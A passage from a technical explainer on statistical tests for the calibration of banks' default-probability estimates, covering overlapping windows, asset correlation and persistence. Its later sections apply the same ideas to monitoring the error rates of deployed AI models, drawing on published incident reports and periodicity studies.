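The tester has to supply two numbers that the null hypothesis doesn't determine. One is the ratio of persisting borrowers' risk to that of the whole portfolio, which Kurth and colleagues expect to be close to 1. The other, μ_old, is an upper limit on the average PD at the first few dates. Setting μ_old to PD_max can produce a negative variance when the history is short and PDs are low, so Kurth and colleagues cap μ_old.

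The choice of μ_old can reverse the ranking of the two methods. In the example with 60 dates and persisting borrowers, a μ_old of 20% gives a bound of 48% of the equal-PD variance, just below the 49% from the unrestricted programme. If the tester instead assumes that the first dates had an average PD of 1%, like the rest, the bound rises to 81%. The supposedly cruder formula then gives a wider acceptance range than the programme, because this assumption rules out the sudden drop in risk after the first three dates.

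### How much data the normal curve needs

The acceptance range also depends on the normal approximation. Kurth and colleagues' three rules of thumb (at least 30 dates, at least two borrowers on each, a size ratio of at least 1 to 10) come from a handful of simulated cases. With one borrower on eight dates and ten on the other 48, the normal approximation fitted badly. Doubling all these numbers gave useful results. The fit was still good with two borrowers on half of the 56 dates and 20 on the other half.

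A large total number of borrowers does not guarantee that the average default rate is approximately normal. Kurth and colleagues give the example of two dates, one with 999 borrowers and one with a single borrower. That single borrower defaults with a probability of 1%, and the average of the two default rates is then at least 50%. An average that high would be practically impossible under a normal curve.

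The minimum of 30 dates comes from simulations of separate years, but 30 quarterly windows cover only eight and a quarter years. If all the borrowers persist, the average of the 30 windows is about as precise as the average of 7.8 separate years. Matching the precision of 30 separate years would take about 119 quarterly windows, or just over 30 years of data, far more than the five-year minimum in the EBA guidelines.

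The rules also set no minimum for the expected number of defaults. A grade with a PD of 1%, two borrowers and 30 quarterly dates satisfies all three conditions. If the bank replaces any borrower who defaults, the expected number of defaults over the history is 0.165. The acceptance range runs from below zero to 5.9%. A single default in the middle of the history counts in four windows and raises the long-run rate to 6.7%, so the grade fails. The grade fails this way about 13% of the time when the PD is correct. A portfolio of 1,000 borrowers with an average PD of 1% has about ten defaults a year and avoids this problem. A tester with a small grade should calculate the expected number of defaults before relying on the normal curve. When that number is low, it would be safer to calculate the rejection probability directly, as in this example.

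### The assumption of independent borrowers

All these variances, including the equal-PD variance, assume that different borrowers default independently. Kurth and colleagues describe this assumption as standard and "sufficiently conservative" for calibrating rating models. Wosnitza, however, reports that banks and researchers broadly agree that independence is generally inappropriate for modelling credit risk.

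The two statements are compatible if "conservative" has its supervisory meaning, because borrowers who default together make the test reject too many sound models. The variance floor also makes it reject too many, so the two errors add up. Switching from the floor to the equal-PD variance removes only the floor's error, which is the smaller of the two, so the false-alarm rate can still be far above 5%.

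Blöchlinger (2012), in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, points out that a bank usually has many borrowers but only a few periods of data, and that allowing for even a small correlation between borrowers can turn a failed validation into a pass.

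## Defaults that cluster in time: common shocks and persistence

A bank's borrowers share the same economy, so a bad year for one is often a bad year for many. Credit risk analysts usually describe this with a one-factor model, in which the factor represents everything that affects all borrowers at once. The model can produce both clusters of defaults within a year and runs of consecutive bad years.

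### The one-factor model

Casellina and colleagues write the financial condition of borrower i in year t as

z_{i,t} = √ρ·y_t + √(1 − ρ)·u_{i,t}.

Here y_t is the shared factor and u_{i,t} is the borrower's own factor, which is standard normal and independent of other borrowers' factors. The borrower defaults if z falls below a threshold c, which the modeller sets so that the default probability, averaged over all states of the economy, equals the PD. The weight ρ is called the asset correlation because z stood for the value of a firm's assets in the original model. If ρ = 0, borrowers default independently.

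The shared factor depends on its own past:

y_t = ψ·y_{t−1} + e_t,

where e_t is new each year and ψ is the persistence. With ψ = 0, last year's economy has no bearing on this year's.

Take ψ = 0 first, so that y has a standard normal distribution. Once y is known, the borrowers default independently of one another, each with probability

f(y) = Φ( (c − √ρ·y)/√(1 − ρ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a PD of 5% and ρ = 5%, this probability is 4.6% in an average year (y = 0), 1.6% in a very good one (y = 2) and 11.0% in a very bad one (y = −2). The distribution is lopsided. In 57% of years the default probability is below the PD, and the remaining years make up for it by being further above.

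### Why more borrowers do not average a common shock away

For n borrowers with the same PD, the variance of one year's default rate is

PD(1 − PD)/n + (1 − 1/n)·Var f(y).

The first term is the binomial variance, which shrinks as the portfolio grows. The second comes from the economy and hardly depends on n. In the example above, f(y) has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. If 10,000 borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation of their default rate would be 0.22 points. With the common shock, it is 2.39 points, about the same as for 84 independent borrowers.

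*Validation of Default Probabilities* shows this with an even simpler model, which multiplies every borrower's PD by the same random number between 0 and 2. If the average PD is 3%, the default rate of a very large portfolio settles at 3% times that number, which is almost never exactly 3%. A two-sided test that assumes independence is therefore certain to reject a calibrated model once the portfolio is large enough. A one-sided test does a little better because it rejects only when defaults are too high. In the one-factor example, its false-alarm rate levels off at 43%, the share of years in which the actual default probability exceeds the predicted PD.

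### Early corrections and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. Tasche's traffic-light paper of 2003 adjusted the limits for an assumed correlation, and Casellina and colleagues trace a "correlated binomial test" to work by Balthazar in 2004 and Tasche in 2005. For a large portfolio and ψ = 0, the one-sided 5% threshold is

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + 1.645·√ρ)/√(1 − ρ) ).

For small portfolios, the tester instead averages the binomial distribution over all values of y. With 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, setting ρ to 5% rather than zero raises the 95th percentile from 15 defaults to 20.

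This restores the false-alarm rate but makes the test much weaker. According to a 2005 Basel Committee working paper quoted in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, tests that allow for correlation would detect only fairly obvious miscalibration. In the example, the threshold for a very large portfolio is 9.5%. If the true PD were 8% instead of 5%, the portfolio would still pass 72% of the time. Adding borrowers would not improve this. Only more years of data would help, provided they bring new information.

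Researchers have disagreed about how much this dependence matters in practice. *Estimating and Validating Long-Run Probability of Default* (Miu and Ozdemir, 2007) describes 2004 simulations by Blochwitz and colleagues suggesting that ignoring both kinds of dependence does not lead to unacceptably many errors. Miu and Ozdemir object that the simulations used asset correlations of at most 9%, which they believe is lower than in most practical cases.

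Miu and Ozdemir simulated 5,000 default histories for each of four cases, with PDs of 0.5% or 2% and histories as short as ten years. Confidence intervals that allowed for both ρ and ψ excluded the true PD about as often as they should. Leaving out persistence led to significantly more errors, especially in short histories. They also tried a common shortcut, which takes the plain average of the default rates and calculates its uncertainty from their spread. These intervals were too narrow, and most of the errors made the true PD look too high, which could lead a bank to cut a correct PD. This is probably because a run of good years lowers both the average and the spread, so the interval is narrowest when the average is too low.

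### How persistent default rates are

The rating agency Standard & Poor's publishes annual default rates for firms it rates "B", well below investment grade. In *Moment Estimators for Autocorrelated Time Series and their Application to Default Correlations*, Frei and Wunsch (2018) report a correlation of 46.5% between one year's rate and the next from 1981 to 2016. With only 36 annual rates, that figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Casellina and colleagues find an average of roughly 40% in their European data, which cover just eight years, and cite estimates by Blümke of around 80%.

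The persistence of a grade's default rate depends largely on how the bank assigns its ratings. If it uses point-in-time ratings, it downgrades firms as soon as a recession begins. Each grade then always contains firms with about the same current risk, and its default rate should show little persistence. With through-the-cycle ratings, firms stay in their grades while the economy changes, so each grade's default rate rises and falls with the economy. Frei and Wunsch point out that banks often prefer through-the-cycle ratings because they keep risk figures stable. They add that even ratings meant to be point-in-time usually lag behind events, which brings some persistence back.

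*Validation of Default Probabilities* argues that the errors of a calibrated forecast must be uncorrelated from year to year, because whoever makes next year's forecast already knows last year's error and should have used it. This holds if the forecast is updated every year with current information, and a tester can then combine the annual results as if they were independent. But a long-run PD leaves out the current state of the economy, so its errors can run in the same direction for years without making it wrong. The argument also fails for overlapping windows, because on 1 April nobody yet knows how many defaults the window that began on 1 January will contain.

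### Correcting for correlation and persistence together

Casellina and colleagues derive a threshold that depends on both ρ and ψ. They check it by simulating portfolios of 500 to 10,000 borrowers, with a million runs for each combination of settings, and they give the corrected tests the true values of ρ and ψ. The table shows how often each one-sided 5% test rejected a calibrated model when the portfolio had 10,000 borrowers, a PD of 5% and ρ = 5%.

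| Persistence ψ | Binomial test | Corrected for ρ only | Corrected for ρ and ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.8% | 5.0% | – |
| 40% | 36.7% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 36.2% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 34.6% | 11.9% | 4.9% |

The binomial test did less badly with smaller portfolios and lower PDs. With 500 borrowers, it rejected 21.9% of the time at a PD of 5% and 10.3% of the time at a PD of 0.5%. This is to be expected, because the binomial variance is larger relative to the common shock in such portfolios.

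In the table, persistence seems to spoil even a test that looks at a single year, even though persistence is a relation between years. This happens because raising ψ makes the shocks in each year bigger, as well as making them last longer. Casellina and colleagues give the new part e_t a variance of one whatever the value of ψ, so the variance of the shared factor y is 1/(1 − ψ²), which is 1 without persistence, 1.19 at ψ = 40% and 2.78 at ψ = 80%.

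The size of this effect is easy to calculate. The correlation between the conditions of two borrowers in the same year becomes

[ρ/(1 − ψ²)] / [ρ/(1 − ψ²) + 1 − ρ],

which is 12.8% for ρ = 5% and ψ = 80%. A tester who ignored persistence altogether but used an asset correlation of 12.8% would get exactly the same threshold. The 11.9% in the table is also the false-alarm rate of a large portfolio when the tester assumes a correlation of 5% and the real one is 12.8%.

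Alternatively, e_t can be multiplied by √(1 − ψ²), which keeps the variance of y at one. Miu and Ozdemir use this scaling, as do Frei and Wunsch, and Casellina and colleagues report that Blümke does too. With this scaling, persistence doesn't change the distribution of a single year's default rate, so correcting for ρ alone would give 5% in every row of the table. Persistence then matters only when the tester combines several years or already knows the previous year's outcome.

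Casellina and colleagues call Blümke's scaling elegant and do not claim that their own is more realistic. They chose theirs to produce more extreme default rates, and so to show how prudent the ordinary binomial test is. For a bank that wants to set a threshold, the fixed-variance version is easier to defend, because estimates of ρ usually come from how much default rates vary. Those estimates already include any extra variation due to persistence, so a tester who then adds ψ counts that variation twice.

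### Results for 45 European banks

Casellina and colleagues then applied both tests to loans to small and medium-sized firms at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. Each of the 2,250 observations covers one grade at one bank in one year, and the median observation has 1,140 borrowers. The ordinary binomial test rejected 301 observations, which accounted for 16.7% of the banks' exposure (the amounts at risk). The rejected share of exposure fell from 23.2% in 2017 to 12.1% in 2024, and they suggest that better data and more cautious PDs may explain the fall.

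In 2023, one large grade failed by a narrow margin. It had a PD of 1.54%, and 166 of its 9,493 borrowers defaulted, a rate of 1.75%. Because the grade held about €29 billion, its failure alone raised that year's flagged share by 3.7 percentage points. With an asset correlation of 5% and no persistence, the threshold would have been about 3.3%, and the grade would have passed easily.

Eight years are too few to estimate ρ and ψ, so Casellina and colleagues assumed values for both. The table shows some of their results and the correlation between borrowers that each pair of values implies under their scaling.

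| Assumed ρ | Assumed ψ | Implied correlation between borrowers | Share of exposure flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 40% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| 3% | 40% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 3% | 80% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 12.8% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 23.6% | 2.9% |

The paper's headline range of 2.9% to 3.5% comes from the last two rows, with ψ = 80%. Its data suggest a persistence nearer 40%, but the paper uses the higher value to represent an extreme case. The flagged share depends almost entirely on the implied correlation, whichever pair of values produces it. If the variance of the shared factor were fixed at one, the same asset correlations of 5% to 10% would give a share of roughly 6% to 4%. That is still far below 16.7%, so the main finding holds that most of the failures under the binomial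 test disappear once the test allows for borrowers defaulting together.

The effect on capital shrinks too. Casellina and colleagues calculate how far the banks' Tier 1 capital ratio (their highest-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) would fall if they raised every failing PD just enough to pass. The ratio falls by 10.3 basis points (0.103 percentage points) under the binomial test and by 3.8 basis points under the test that assumes ρ = 5% and ψ = 80%.

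The corrected share can include false alarms, so it doesn't measure the share of loans with a bad PD, although the paper calls these loans "miscalibrated exposures". A 5% test would reject about 112 of 2,250 grades even if every PD were exactly right, and the corrected test with ρ = 5% and ψ = 80% rejected only 83. False alarms should be rarer than 5% in these data because the banks' PDs were on average 1.5 times the observed default rates. Some of the 83 may well be real failures, but we can't tell how many from the count alone. A pass doesn't mean much at this level of correlation either, for the reason the Basel Committee gave.

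### Looking at several years: the order test

A supervisor may care more about a pattern of bad years than about a single one. Blümke proposed a test for such a pattern in 2012, which Casellina and colleagues also apply. The tester compares the second-highest of a grade's annual default rates with a critical value, so one exceptional year isn't enough for the grade to fail.

Let F be the probability that one year's default rate stays below x. The second-highest of T rates is below x if all the rates are, or all but one. If the years are independent, this has probability

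F^T + T·F^(T−1)·(1 − F),

and the tester chooses x to make it 95%. (The paper prints 5% at this point, but its critical values correspond to 95%.) With eight years, F has to be 95.4%. For a PD of 1% and ρ = 5%, the critical value is a default rate of 2.27%. With 15 years it rises to 2.66%, because a longer history is more likely to contain two very bad years by chance.

The formula assumes that the years are independent. Casellina and colleagues simulated five million default histories for each case, using ρ = 5% throughout. For a PD of 1% and eight years, the test rejected 5.3% of calibrated grades without persistence and 11.2% with ψ = 40%. With ψ = 40% and 15 years, it rejected 12.0%, so a longer history did not help. When borrowers defaulted independently, the test never rejected, because its critical value allowed for shocks that did not occur.

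Part of this increase again comes from the growing variance of the shared factor. At ψ = 40% the implied correlation is 5.9%, and if years were independent, the test would reject about 7% of the time at that correlation. The rest of the rise to 11.2% comes from persistence, because one bad year makes another much more likely.

In the bank data, the order test flagged 16.1% of exposure even though it allowed for correlation, compared with 12.1% for the ordinary binomial test in 2024. Casellina and colleagues explain that the order test covers all eight years, while the binomial result covers only one. The order test also flagged grades with lower PDs. But it assumed no persistence, and the data suggest persistence of 40%, so some of the extra rejections are probably false alarms.

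### What persistence does to the long-run average

The calibration test of Kurth and colleagues uses the average default rate over the whole history. Persistence matters a great deal for this average, even when it leaves the distribution of each single year's rate unchanged. Suppose a bank averages eight separate annual default rates for a portfolio of 10,000 borrowers, with a PD of 5%, ρ = 5%, and the variance of the shared factor fixed at one. The table shows how persistence affects a two-sided 5% test under a normal approximation.

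| Persistence ψ | Standard deviation of the eight-year average | False alarms if the tester assumes independent borrowers | False alarms if the tester allows for ρ but not ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 points | 86% | 5% |
| 40% | 1.20 points | 90% | 17% |
| 80% | 1.84 points | 93% | 37% |

Most of the error comes from assuming that defaults are independent, which gives a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points for the average, less than a tenth of the true value. But a test that allows for common shocks and still treats the years as independent has a false-alarm rate of 17% at a level of persistence that looks quite ordinary in default data. With ψ = 40%, the eight years provide about as much information as four independent years, and with ψ = 80%, they provide less than two would.

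These are separate years. For overlapping windows, Wosnitza derives the variance from the weighted sum of monthly default counts. If D_t is the number of defaults in month t, N the number of borrowers and T the number of monthly windows, the variance of the long-run average rate is approximately

(1/T)·(12/N)²·( Var(D_t) + 2·Σ Cov(D_t, D_{t−Δ}) ),

where the sum runs over the lags Δ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expression in the large brackets is the long-run variance of the monthly counts.

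Serial dependence appears in the covariances between months, and common shocks within a month increase Var(D_t). Kurth and colleagues' overlap correction accounts for neither effect.

Weak correlation between months can substantially increase the uncertainty in a long-run default rate. Suppose a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers averages one default a month over eight years of monthly windows, and the monthly counts have a variance of one. If the months are independent, the standard deviation of the long-run annual rate is 0.12 percentage points. If neighbouring months instead have a correlation of 0.3, which shrinks by a tenth with each further month, the covariances sum to 3. This multiplies the variance of the rate by 7 (1 + 2 × 3) and raises its standard deviation to 0.32 points. An analyst looking at the monthly counts might dismiss a correlation of 0.3, particularly with so few defaults.

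The approximation needs a history much longer than the time over which months remain correlated. Wosnitza also derives a correction for shorter histories, but in that derivation the weights of the monthly counts keep rising after they should have levelled off at 12. For lags of a year or more, the exact factor on each covariance is 1 − Δ/T. With T = 60 monthly windows and a lag of Δ = 24 months, this is 0.6, whereas the paper's appendix gives 0.9. Both the approximation and the correction therefore overstate the variance when the history is short and bad periods persist.

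Wosnitza names the assumption of a constant number of borrowers as an important limitation. A bank may lend less in a recession, so the portfolio shrinks just as defaults rise, and the default rate then varies more than the number of defaults does. Counting defaults by borrowers who joined after a window began probably has the opposite effect, because including these extra defaults makes the variance too large as long as they are not negatively correlated with the defaults that the rules count. To use a normal curve, the tester must also assume that the default rates behave the same way throughout the history and that the dependence between distant periods fades. A permanent change in the bank's lending would violate the first assumption.

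### Why estimated asset correlations are often too low

A tester who uses the one-factor model needs a value for ρ. A common method converts each annual default rate into a normal quantile, calculates the variance V of these quantiles, and sets

ρ = V/(1 + V).

This is correct for a very large portfolio in which every borrower has the same PD, if V is the true variance. It would return 12.8% on a long enough history generated by the growing-variance model with ρ = 5% and ψ = 80%. Using both that estimate and ψ in the correction would be the double counting mentioned above.

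Correlation estimates from real histories tend to be too low. One reason is that when default rates are persistent, a short history may cover only part of an economic cycle, so the rates lie closer to their own average than to the true one and seem to vary less than they do. Frei and Wunsch simulated 20 years of quarterly default rates with a true correlation of 5% and a persistence of 0.7 from one quarter to the next. A standard estimator, based on the average of the squared default rates, was 11.5% too low on average, compared with less than 3.5% when the quarters were independent. Adding terms for the observed autocorrelation reduced the error to 2.2%. They also describe an opposite error in small portfolios, where chance differences between individual borrowers add to the variation and make the correlation look too high.

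The other reason is that banks pool borrowers with different PDs to get enough defaults. Suppose half the borrowers can't default and the other half have a PD of 10% with an asset correlation of 10%. The pooled default rate has a mean of 5%. Because common shocks don't affect the safe half, its variance is the same as that of a uniform portfolio with a PD of 5% and a correlation of only 7.1%.

Wosnitza measured this bias by simulating 20-year histories for portfolios of 10,000 borrowers, with asset correlations up to 30%, average PDs from 0.5% to 8%, and varying differences between safe and risky borrowers. The estimates were too low at every average PD. The gap grew with the true correlation and with how well the ratings separated future defaulters from other borrowers, which fits earlier work by Wunderer. Many banks try to compensate by using the upper end of a confidence interval, but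 the usual 95% and 99% intervals were not wide enough.

Wosnitza proposes multiplying the estimate by the ratio of true to estimated correlation found in the simulation. The right multiplier depends on the true correlation, which the bank doesn't know, so the bank would have to start from a guess. The simulation also draws the shared factor independently each year, so the multiplier does not account for the effect of persistence that Frei and Wunsch found.

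The pooling bias matters most when the bank applies an estimate from the whole portfolio to a single grade. In the example with two halves, the estimate of 7.1% gives almost exactly the right threshold for the pooled default rate, because it reproduces that rate's variation. But if the bank used 7.1% to test the risky half alone, a nominal 5% test would give false alarms about 7.7% of the time.

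## Applying the test to a deployed model's errors

No known published study applies the test of Kurth and colleagues to an AI model's errors. The nearest counterpart is the method in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023), which compares a model's current accuracy with a baseline, such as 95%, and raises an alarm only if the two differ by more than a tolerance, such as one percentage point. Heinrichs's method estimates current accuracy by smoothing recent measurements, whereas the bank test averages window rates over the whole history. Heinrichs's method allows for serial dependence, but the simulations covered only mild dependence. In the strongest case, neighbouring measurements had a correlation of 0.4 and more distant ones were uncorrelated.

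Other monitoring methods often assume independence. The theory in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026), for example, requires independent samples. The paper builds on the Population Stability Index, which lenders also use to monitor credit scorecards. The index compares how inputs divide into categories at two times, so it detects a change in what users ask but not in how often the model is wrong. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the index raised alarms on nearly all 30 days of a drift-free trial when each day had fewer than about 200 samples.

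A public tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, runs 50 programming tasks a day. According to the news item *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker treats the results as Bernoulli trials, meaning independent trials with the same chance of success. A change in the pass rate has to exceed 13.8 percentage points to be significant over one day (50 results), but only 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 results). The four-week threshold is right only if bad days do not cluster.

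### From borrowers to checked outputs

Most parts of the bank test have an obvious equivalent.

| Bank test | Deployed model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower on the list | Output that someone checks | A borrower may stay for years, but an output gets one verdict |
| Default within a year | Error by a fixed criterion | The verdict may be late, missing or wrong |
| PD | Expected error rate | The expected rate often comes from a small test before release |
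| Rating grade | Task type, or a band of stated confidence | Cases within a task type can differ far more in difficulty |
| One-year window, moved quarterly | 28-day window, moved daily or weekly | The model can change during the window |
| Persisting borrower | Output that falls in two windows | The same verdict counts in both |

A confidence band might contain all the answers the model gave with 90% to 95% stated confidence, which have an expected error rate of about 7.5%. A 28-day window is more convenient than a calendar month because it always contains four of each weekday, so any weekly pattern in the errors cancels out.

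The overlap correction is easier for model outputs than for loans. An output from the shared days is an error in both windows or in neither, so the operator doesn't need Kurth and colleagues' assumption about when in the year a borrower defaults. If errors are independent and every window has the same number of outputs, the correlation between two windows' error rates is the share of outputs they have in common. Windows that start a week apart share 21 of their 28 days, which gives a correlation of 0.75. An operator who used the bank formula unchanged would multiply the shared time (0.75) by the share of persisting cases (also 0.75) and get 0.56, which is too low.

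Overlapping windows are also less useful here. They help banks catch short loans that fall between reference dates, but a daily record of checked outputs has no such gaps. The windows also give less weight to outputs near the start and end of the record. Over 182 days, this makes the variance of the average across all 28-day windows 10% higher than that of the plain average of the outputs, even if errors are independent. An operator can plot the rolling rate and still run the test on the plain average.

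Another difference is that a bank knows on the reference date which borrowers belong to the window, while an AI operator can't list the requests that users will send over the next 28 days. On that date, the operator can fix only the rule for choosing which outputs to check.

### Verdicts, baselines and updates

The definition of an error can matter as much as the statistics. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) put about 100 everyday tasks to a range of models once a day. It counted an answer as wrong if the model took more than five minutes or added text that the prompt had told it to leave out, even if the answer was right. One model, Kimi K2.6, timed out 8% of the time. Under this rule, a slow server raises the error rate even though the model is no less capable.

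Grading mistakes also distort the recorded error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors and wrongly fail 1% of correct answers. They will then record a true error rate of 4% as 4.56%. This does little harm if the expected rate comes from the same reviewers' grades. If the operator replaces them with an automatic grader halfway through the history, the recorded rate may jump without any change in the model.

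A bank knows after a year whether each borrower has defaulted. Whether an AI model's output was correct may become clear in minutes, as when a program fails its tests, or in months, as with a forecast, and for many outputs it never does. If outputs count as correct until an error is found, these delays make the measured error rate too low in the most recent windows. For example, if a third of errors take more than a week to find, a true error rate of 4% appears as 2.7% or less over the latest week. Checking a random sample is necessary even when users report errors, because they report only the mistakes they notice.

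When there is no feedback, Heinrichs suggests monitoring the confidence of the model's predictions instead. In experiments with small classifiers on artificial data, monitoring confidence gave similar results to monitoring accuracy. However, a model can be confidently wrong, so steady confidence doesn't guarantee a steady error rate.

The expected rate is usually an estimate as well. If it comes from a pre-release test of 5,000 outputs, a figure of 4% has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. After 182,000 checks in use, the observed rate has a standard error of only 0.046 points if errors are independent. The bank test treats the PD as exact, which is suitable when an operator has promised a 4% error rate and wants to know whether the service meets it. But an operator checking whether the rate has changed since the pre-release test has to include the uncertainty of both figures, because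 the bank test would ignore the larger one.

The model may also change during a window. If an update raises the error rate from 4% to 6% halfway through, the window's average is 5%, and the full increase appears only two weeks later. In a trial run, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fall slightly between 26 and 27 July 2026. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a connection, but the fall was small and could also be due to chance.

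### Faults that last for days or weeks

Developers' incident reports describe faults that could make errors cluster. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes two bugs that overlapped in time. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and its impact increased from 29 August. The other affected some Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later published a postmortem on three bugs in all. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, on 31 August.

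One of the bugs sent requests to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", according to timkellogg.me's summary of the postmortem, *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025), so a session sent to the wrong server kept going there. This makes errors cluster within conversations as well as within weeks. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs by reading ten answers from each of 100 conversations, and errors in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the error rate is then 2.8 times what it would be if errors were independent, and a nominal 5% test that assumes independence gives false alarms 24% of the time. Checking one answer from each of 1,000 conversations would avoid the problem of correlation within conversations.

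Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the product around the model:

- A lower default level of reasoning effort, from 4 March to 7 April.
- A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, from 26 March to 10 April.
- An instruction to write shorter answers, from 16 to 20 April.

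At least one of these changes was in effect for about 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. Each change affected a different part of the traffic, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Its usual evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal tests, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so two operators with the same model could have seen quite different error rates.

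These incidents explain how errors could cluster, but the accounts give no daily error rates from which to calculate a correlation.

### What the measured series show

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025 and scored 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no significant trend. They attribute about 20% of the variance of the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly rhythms, which together moved the average score over a range of 0.139. They suspect the provider saves computing effort when its servers are busy, but they did not test this.

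The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than it looks. Tschisgale and Wulff tested each of the 87 frequencies above zero separately at the 5% level. About four would pass by chance in a series with no rhythm, and they report six. The total variance is also evidence against a strong rhythm. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent scores should have a variance of about 0.0068. The variance implied by their table is 0.0069, whereas rhythms as strong as the ones they report would have raised it to about 0.0080. Some rhythm may be real, but the series is close to what independent answers would produce.

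Even a real weekly cycle would have little effect on a test that covers whole weeks, because the good and bad days cancel out. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data over one or more full weeks. But a fault that lasts three weeks and then disappears does not cancel out.

The other measurements cover shorter periods. From 17 to 31 August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw daily accuracy fluctuate enough to change the ranking of some models, but found no consistent trend. They did not test whether chance could explain the fluctuations or calculate an autocorrelation. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes five days of repeated runs with GPT-4.1. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance was fairly stable. Five days are too few to rule out faults that occur every few months.

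The clearest measured dependence comes from models that forecast numerical series. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models on five public datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. They overlap as a bank's one-year windows do. If the errors at separate time steps are independent, the scores of forecasts made k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96.

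Han and colleagues' monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1 and grows when new errors are large compared with earlier ones. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 20. If the error scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. They simulated 60 histories in which nothing changed. The total reached 20 in two or three histories when each forecast had fresh outcomes, but in 58 or 59 when outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast removed the overlap and restored the guarantee in the simulation when the scoring rule was fixed and correct.

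Overlap was only part of the problem on the real datasets. When Han and colleagues scored each forecast distance separately, which removes the direct reuse of outcomes, the monitor still raised an alarm in 21 to 90 of 90 runs, depending on the distance. Most of these runs used a method that keeps adjusting the forecasts, but the unadjusted models' errors also set off the monitor in 39 or 45 of 45 runs, depending on how the monitor scaled them. In the electricity data, errors 168 steps apart were correlated, which matches the weekly cycle in electricity use.

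The 45 runs come from only five datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent runs would be. Some of the alarms may reflect real changes in the data. The errors are differences between predicted and actual numbers, and a chat model's right and wrong answers may behave differently. None of these works reports the day-to-day correlation of a deployed language model's yes/no errors, so an operator would have to measure it.

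### Why the variance floor collapses

Even without serial dependence, the variance floor that Kurth and colleagues use for mixed portfolios fails for many AI models, because it becomes very small when some cases are almost certain to end in default or error. A bank excludes borrowers who are already in default, but nobody removes in advance the questions that a deployed model will almost certainly answer wrongly. Tschisgale and Wulff did screen their physics question, using pilot tests to make sure that GPT-4o would neither almost always solve it nor almost always fail.

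In one row, the average error probability is 4%, the lowest is 0.1% and the highest is 50%. If every case had a probability of 4%, the variance per output would be 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The floor for a steady average is (1 − 0.001 − 0.5) × 0.04 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.02046, which is 53% of 0.0384. The square root of 0.53 is 0.73, so the test rejects at 1.96 × 0.73 = 1.43 true standard deviations, which happens 15% of the time. The other rows use the same calculation, and all of them are worked examples rather than results from a study.

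| Lowest and highest error probability | Floor as a share of the equal-probability variance | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 20% | 84% | 7.3% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 53% | 15% |
| 0.1% and 90% | 13% | 49% |
| 0.1% and 99% | 4% | 71% |
| 0% and 100% | 0% | almost 100% |

In the last row, the acceptance range shrinks to a single value, 4%, so the test rejects any other observed rate.

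These false-alarm rates assume that the observed error rate has the equal-probability variance. It does if the operator checks a random sample of inputs, however much the inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always fails on 4% of users' requests and never on the other 96%. A fixed set of 1,000 requests with this mix gives exactly 40 errors every time. In random samples of 1,000 requests, the number of errors averages 40 with a standard deviation of 6.2, the same as for 1,000 independent answers that each have a 4% chance of error.

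This makes the AI operator's task simpler than the bank's. A bank tests its actual list of borrowers, whose individual PDs it doesn't know. If errors are independent, an operator who samples at random from a large stream of requests can calculate the variance from the average error rate under the null hypothesis, and doesn't need a floor.

The error rate on a fixed set of questions, such as GardenBench's, has a lower variance that depends on each question's probability of error. An operator can estimate this variance by asking each question several times on the same day. A fixed set also helps to separate a change in the model from a change in what users ask, but it can't show whether the model copes with new kinds of request.

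### A worked example over 182 days

Random sampling does not remove serial dependence. If a broken search tool raises the error rate for a week, it also raises the rate among the sampled requests. The figures below, calculated from assumed values, show the size of this effect for a hypothetical service.

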